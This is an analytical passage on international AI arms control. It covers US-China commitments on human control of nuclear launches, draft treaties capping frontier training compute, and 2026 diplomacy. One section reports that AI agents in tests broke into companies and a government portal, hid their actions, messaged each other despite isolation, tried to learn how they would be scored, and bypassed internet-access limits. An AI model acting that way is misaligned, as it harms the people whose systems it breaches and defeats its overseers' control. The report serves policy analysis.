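The risk of shared loss explains why the United States wanted China to make the same promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, which the system's low value does not explain. A false launch by either country would probably lead to retaliation and devastate both, so each gains if the other keeps humans in charge. Together, the two explanations account for the statement better than either does alone, because each leader gave up little by promising not to build a system he did not want, and each had reason to welcome the other's promise.

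Governments want warning software, and the shared danger was not enough to produce inspections or limits on it. The nuclear statement resembles China's definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons in that both rule out machines a government would be unlikely to choose. Still, a mistaken nuclear launch would be so destructive that even a modest reduction in its likelihood would be worthwhile. But the restraint will last only as long as governments see little value in automating launch decisions. A government that came to believe an enemy could find its submarines and kill its leaders in a first strike would have a new reason to automate retaliation, and its rivals might not learn that it had done so.

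## Limits on the most capable AI models

When Biden and Xi promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, neither gave up a system he wanted. Governments would give up much more by limiting frontier AI, because a model that could help an army plan attacks can also write software and assist researchers. The ban on blinding lasers still allowed lasers for surgery and range-finding, but negotiators cannot easily separate the military and civilian uses of a general ability to reason and plan.

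Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give further reasons for caution. Unlike nuclear weapons, which governments built and which need large industrial plants, AI is digital and is being built by private companies. It also changes so fast that diplomats may still be discussing last year's systems. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that "the timing for AI arms control may not be now" and recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce danger through openness and cooperation without setting limits. Their point about industrial plants is weaker for frontier models, which need large data centres.

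### A ban on building superintelligence

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so the draft limits how much computation developers may use in training.

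| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved methods, and need the consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of models older than the agreement, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

The draft treats anyone who breaks these rules as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove what a developer intended. Proving intent was the difficulty with older rules about a weapon's purpose. An international technical body could exempt safe projects such as medical software and self-driving cars.

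The agreement would come before superintelligence exists but after large training runs have begun. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about three times that many. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty also set limits below what states already had and made navies scrap dozens of large warships.

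The draft would require anyone who owned more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would take nearly two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone could try to cheat by combining many small groups of chips, so the draft also restricts fast connections between them.

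The agreement also bans research into better training methods, which is probably its most controversial part. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train when the agreement begins would take 10²² about 4.2 years later, and its developer would no longer have to report it. Scher and colleagues propose checking the research ban through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblower protection. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Their research would still be much harder to monitor than chips, which inspectors can count.

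The agreement would have no end date. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. That could take decades. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but this right would be worth very little. The state would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and if it later tried to build superintelligence, other states could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb them.

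The main reason for states to join the agreement is fear of human extinction, and Scher and colleagues argue that governments should find even a 10 per cent chance of it unacceptable. States that joined could also run monitored AI chips, while outsiders would face export controls and possibly sanctions. The United States and China would lead because they have most of the frontier developers and enough influence to bring in others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

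The two leading states would also be the hardest to police. A council that initially consisted only of the United States and China would have to agree unanimously to any surprise inspection, so either could block one at its own sites. The draft also lets both countries use their own intelligence services, but in a dispute between them, those services might be their only way to check compliance.

### A temporary cap

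Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a similar cap on training computation should end. Earlier proposals included little about this, although a government will want to know before it signs. Finke reviewed nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and found that none specified what would count as achieving its purpose. Most only had terms for a dissatisfied state to leave.

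Finke judges ways of ending a cap by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the danger may not be over by then. Companies would spend the last months preparing to resume, and everyone with a stake in the decision would know when to lobby.

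Other conditions have different faults. A panel of experts could decide when AI had become safe enough, but governments might not accept its judgement. States could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause one. An accident-free period with restricted models would also be weak evidence that stronger ones were safe.

The recommended agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. Finke bases the proposal on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before they knew what cuts to make. Unlike the convention, the agreement would impose a limit from the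 beginning, in this case on AI developers.

A state could leave the agreement with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, the members would have time to respond.

This cap would slow AI development but not stop it. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, five years of better methods would be equivalent to a 243-fold increase in computation. Methods might improve more slowly under a cap, because researchers could not test their ideas in the largest runs.

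| | Superintelligence ban (2025) | Temporary cap (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What states limit | Training runs, unmonitored chips and research | Training runs |
| First members | The United States and China | NATO members and China |
| When it ends | No date; leaders lift it when they judge the danger to be over | After five years, unless the parties agree on new conditions or a two-year extension |
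| How a state leaves | 12 months' notice, after giving up large chip clusters | Four months' notice |
| Why states join | Fear of extinction, access to AI chips, pressure from the leading powers | Fear of catastrophe, with a way out if their view changes |

The temporary cap should be easier to negotiate. Under Fearon's model, governments would bargain less stubbornly over terms that will soon expire, and a government unsure about the danger could treat the five years as a trial. But the cap expires unless it is renewed, so a state that came to expect victory could let it lapse, as several powers did with the balloon ban.

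Both designs depend on governments fearing AI, and neither creates that fear. Finke assumes that governments regard AI much as they regarded nuclear war in the 1960s, and cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. Scher and colleagues write that in 2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop.

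### The case against a limit

A leading state has the most to lose from a limit. Daley points out that if a large enough lead would give a state a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader has no reason to let rivals monitor its training runs, let alone stop the runs. A halt would also delay medical and economic benefits that most experts expect, to prevent a catastrophe whose likelihood they disagree about.

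Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful technology and the American lead, but argue that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely than 10 per cent, with far fewer lives at stake. This is a strong argument for anyone who thinks the risk from AI is as high as 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey they cite, only 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. The argument also depends on the agreement removing most of the risk. A secret project could still succeed, and an air strike on a data centre could start a war.

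Scher and colleagues also reject the objection that governments should wait until they can see the danger, because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. They add that once such a model exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, which would require much more intrusive inspections. This is their best argument for acting early, because it depends only on a model being easier to prevent than to control once people have copies, not on exactly how likely extinction is.

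Scher and colleagues doubt that a short pause would be enough. Some companies hope it would be, because AI systems could soon do the research needed to control their successors. Scher and colleagues argue that a system clever enough to do this research may be hard to trust, while an earlier, safer system may not be clever enough. But they concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. If they are right about that, a treaty like Finke's would be worth having even if nobody could negotiate the one they propose.

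Critics also fear that an agreement would be oppressive, because governments would track researchers and inspect computers, and two powerful states could veto other countries' training runs. Scher and colleagues respond that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, which would be a worse concentration of power. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and someone can control it. If it is distant, governments would gain the surveillance powers long before the agreement prevented anything.

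The military strikes are harder to defend. Under the draft, members are asked not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but a country under attack would probably disagree, and against a nuclear-armed state the threat would be either not credible or extremely dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty set conditions on force that states might use anyway.

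### More useful and harder to control

In 2026 developers and independent evaluators published better evidence on how useful frontier models are and how hard they are to control. METR, an American evaluation organisation, measures usefulness by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time at tasks of about an hour, and the later Claude Opus 4.5 at tasks of more than five hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives METR's May estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as 16 hours or more.

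These figures are uncertain. METR reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent in March, and it considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A 50 per cent success rate would also be poor for most weapons. Still, the trend gives governments and companies good reason to expect more useful systems soon.

In July, during a test of their abilities, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they were doing, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. No government or criminal had told them to attack the company,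 and the engineers running the test had not intended the attack.

Reports of other failures followed. According to VOA, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

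In a simulation run by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards switched off, carried out an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The newer model may have been more inclined to disobey, or it may only have been better at finishing an attack that both models would attempt, though the difference would hardly matter to the victim of a real attack.

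OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused most other training and testing of its most capable models after one of its agents got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

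OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks even in a fierce commercial race, but they are weak evidence that governments could agree on a longer halt. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, and could expect to keep its models, staff and chips. The pauses also followed accidents, whereas a pre-emptive limit would have to stop developers while their systems still seemed to be working well.

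### What this does to bargaining

The abilities that make an agent useful can also make it hard to control. A useful agent works for hours without supervision, finds ways around obstacles and cooperates with other agents. In July, agents used these abilities to break into a company.

Longer tasks also leave more time for something to go wrong. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance, an invented figure, of exceeding its permission in any hour of work. It would do so in about 10 of 10,000 one-hour tasks, but in about 159 of 10,000 tasks lasting 16 hours. Engineers would have to cut the hourly risk to about a sixteenth to keep the number of incidents constant.

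Greater usefulness makes restraint more expensive, and weaker control makes it more attractive. The effects need not cancel out. In the earlier example of a shared loss, a state gained 5 by deploying a system alone and lost 100 in a catastrophe. If it put the risk at 4 per cent, it expected to gain 0.8. Suppose the system becomes three times as valuable while the risk rises to 10 per cent. The state now expects

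15 × 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = 3.5.

The risk has more than doubled, yet the state has become keener to deploy. The risk would have to exceed about 13 per cent to change the state's decision. Evidence that AI is becoming harder to control will therefore not by itself lead to an agreement if governments are also raising their estimates of what AI is worth.

The 2026 incidents probably raised both those estimates and the fear. A general who reads that hundreds of agents cooperated to break into a company may worry about losing control of such a system but also want one. The harm so far has been limited and has fallen mostly on outsiders. A government can respond to such harm with better security and stricter testing at home. It needs its rival's cooperation mainly if it fears an accident large enough to cross borders.

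Military users have another reason for caution. Fujimoto and Benz describe 2024 simulations in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. These were older models in artificial games, so the results are only a warning about what armies should test before relying on newer ones.

### What companies and the White House wanted

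Before the July breach, at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they would prefer a slower pace of AI development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to Finke. Neither thought his company could leave the race on its own.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary,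 although his company had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

The companies agreed most readily to outside evaluation, the step that least affected their speed. Evaluators can tell the public how dangerous a model is, but a company can give them access and still train as fast as it likes. The offer could still be useful, because governments that later wanted a limit would need inspectors who understood how frontier laboratories work.

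President Trump refused to slow AI down. In September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later that month he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. In Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed global regulation of AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

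The year's incidents thus moved the White House towards supervision by the companies themselves rather than a limit on what they may build. One would expect this from a government that believes it is ahead. It may also reflect Trump's general dislike of regulation, so a different president with the same lead might have acted differently.

### Agreements to talk and to warn

In late September Xi visited Washington, and the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements were almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and scheduled the exchange for November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

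The American name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not for systems far beyond human ability. It doesn't mean the two countries are negotiating over the danger that worries Scher and colleagues. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept using "artificial intelligence".

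The dialogue obliges officials to exchange views. The Straits Times reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said he also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He added that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China. Sharing test methods could help both countries avoid accidents, but it would not stop either from releasing a model that failed a test.

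The incident channel is a slightly bigger commitment, because a warning reveals something a government might prefer to hide. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If they chose the higher threshold Chan expected, they might not have to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

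To have warnings to pass on, each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, Triolo said. He added that each would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Two days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

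Daley examined an agreement to give advance notice of large training runs. He thinks it would suit both countries if neither expects a small lead to last and if avoiding an emergency effort to catch up is worth more than secrecy. But the planned channel covers incidents, not training runs. It could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would give no notice that the other was about to build a much more powerful model.

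### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Beijing's account was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xi's proposal concerned AI as a whole, whereas Bessent described an agreement about armed forces. The accounts do not contradict each other, but an agreement that only one side describes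 in detail is a weak basis for accusing the other of breaking it.

The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders had also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. This is doubtful, because The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. It is also unclear whether the Shenzhen talks counted as the exchange due that month.

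| Kind of agreement | Washington's account | Beijing's account | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| To talk | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November | The same dialogue under another name, with an exchange due in November | Nothing |
| To warn | A channel for serious incidents | A channel for AI incidents | Nothing directly, though each side would have to disclose some failures |
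| To keep humans in control | Agreement that humans take part in military decisions involving AI | Xi's call to keep AI under human control | Possibly some military uses, depending on what "involved" means |
| To limit frontier models | None; Trump opposes global rules | None; Xi calls for coordination on safety | Nothing |

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggested after the September summit that its modest results might be close to the most that relations between the United States and China would allow. He said the United States was ahead, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. In his account, uncertainty about who will lead encourages both countries to keep racing because each still hopes to win, although such uncertainty can also make a ban attractive when both sides fear losing.

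The September agreements could still lead to something larger. Scher and colleagues outline a route to their treaty, starting with a joint declaration by the two leaders, followed by secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of major training runs. By November 2026 the two governments had agreed to create a channel. Reports and notices would be a bigger step because they would reveal what each country was building even when nothing had gone wrong.

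The United States already tries to limit China's access to computing power, but without China's consent. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Export controls may slow a rival, and Washington could offer to relax them in return for a mutual limit. But while they are in force, they give Beijing reason to suspect that any American proposal to cap computing power is meant to keep China behind.
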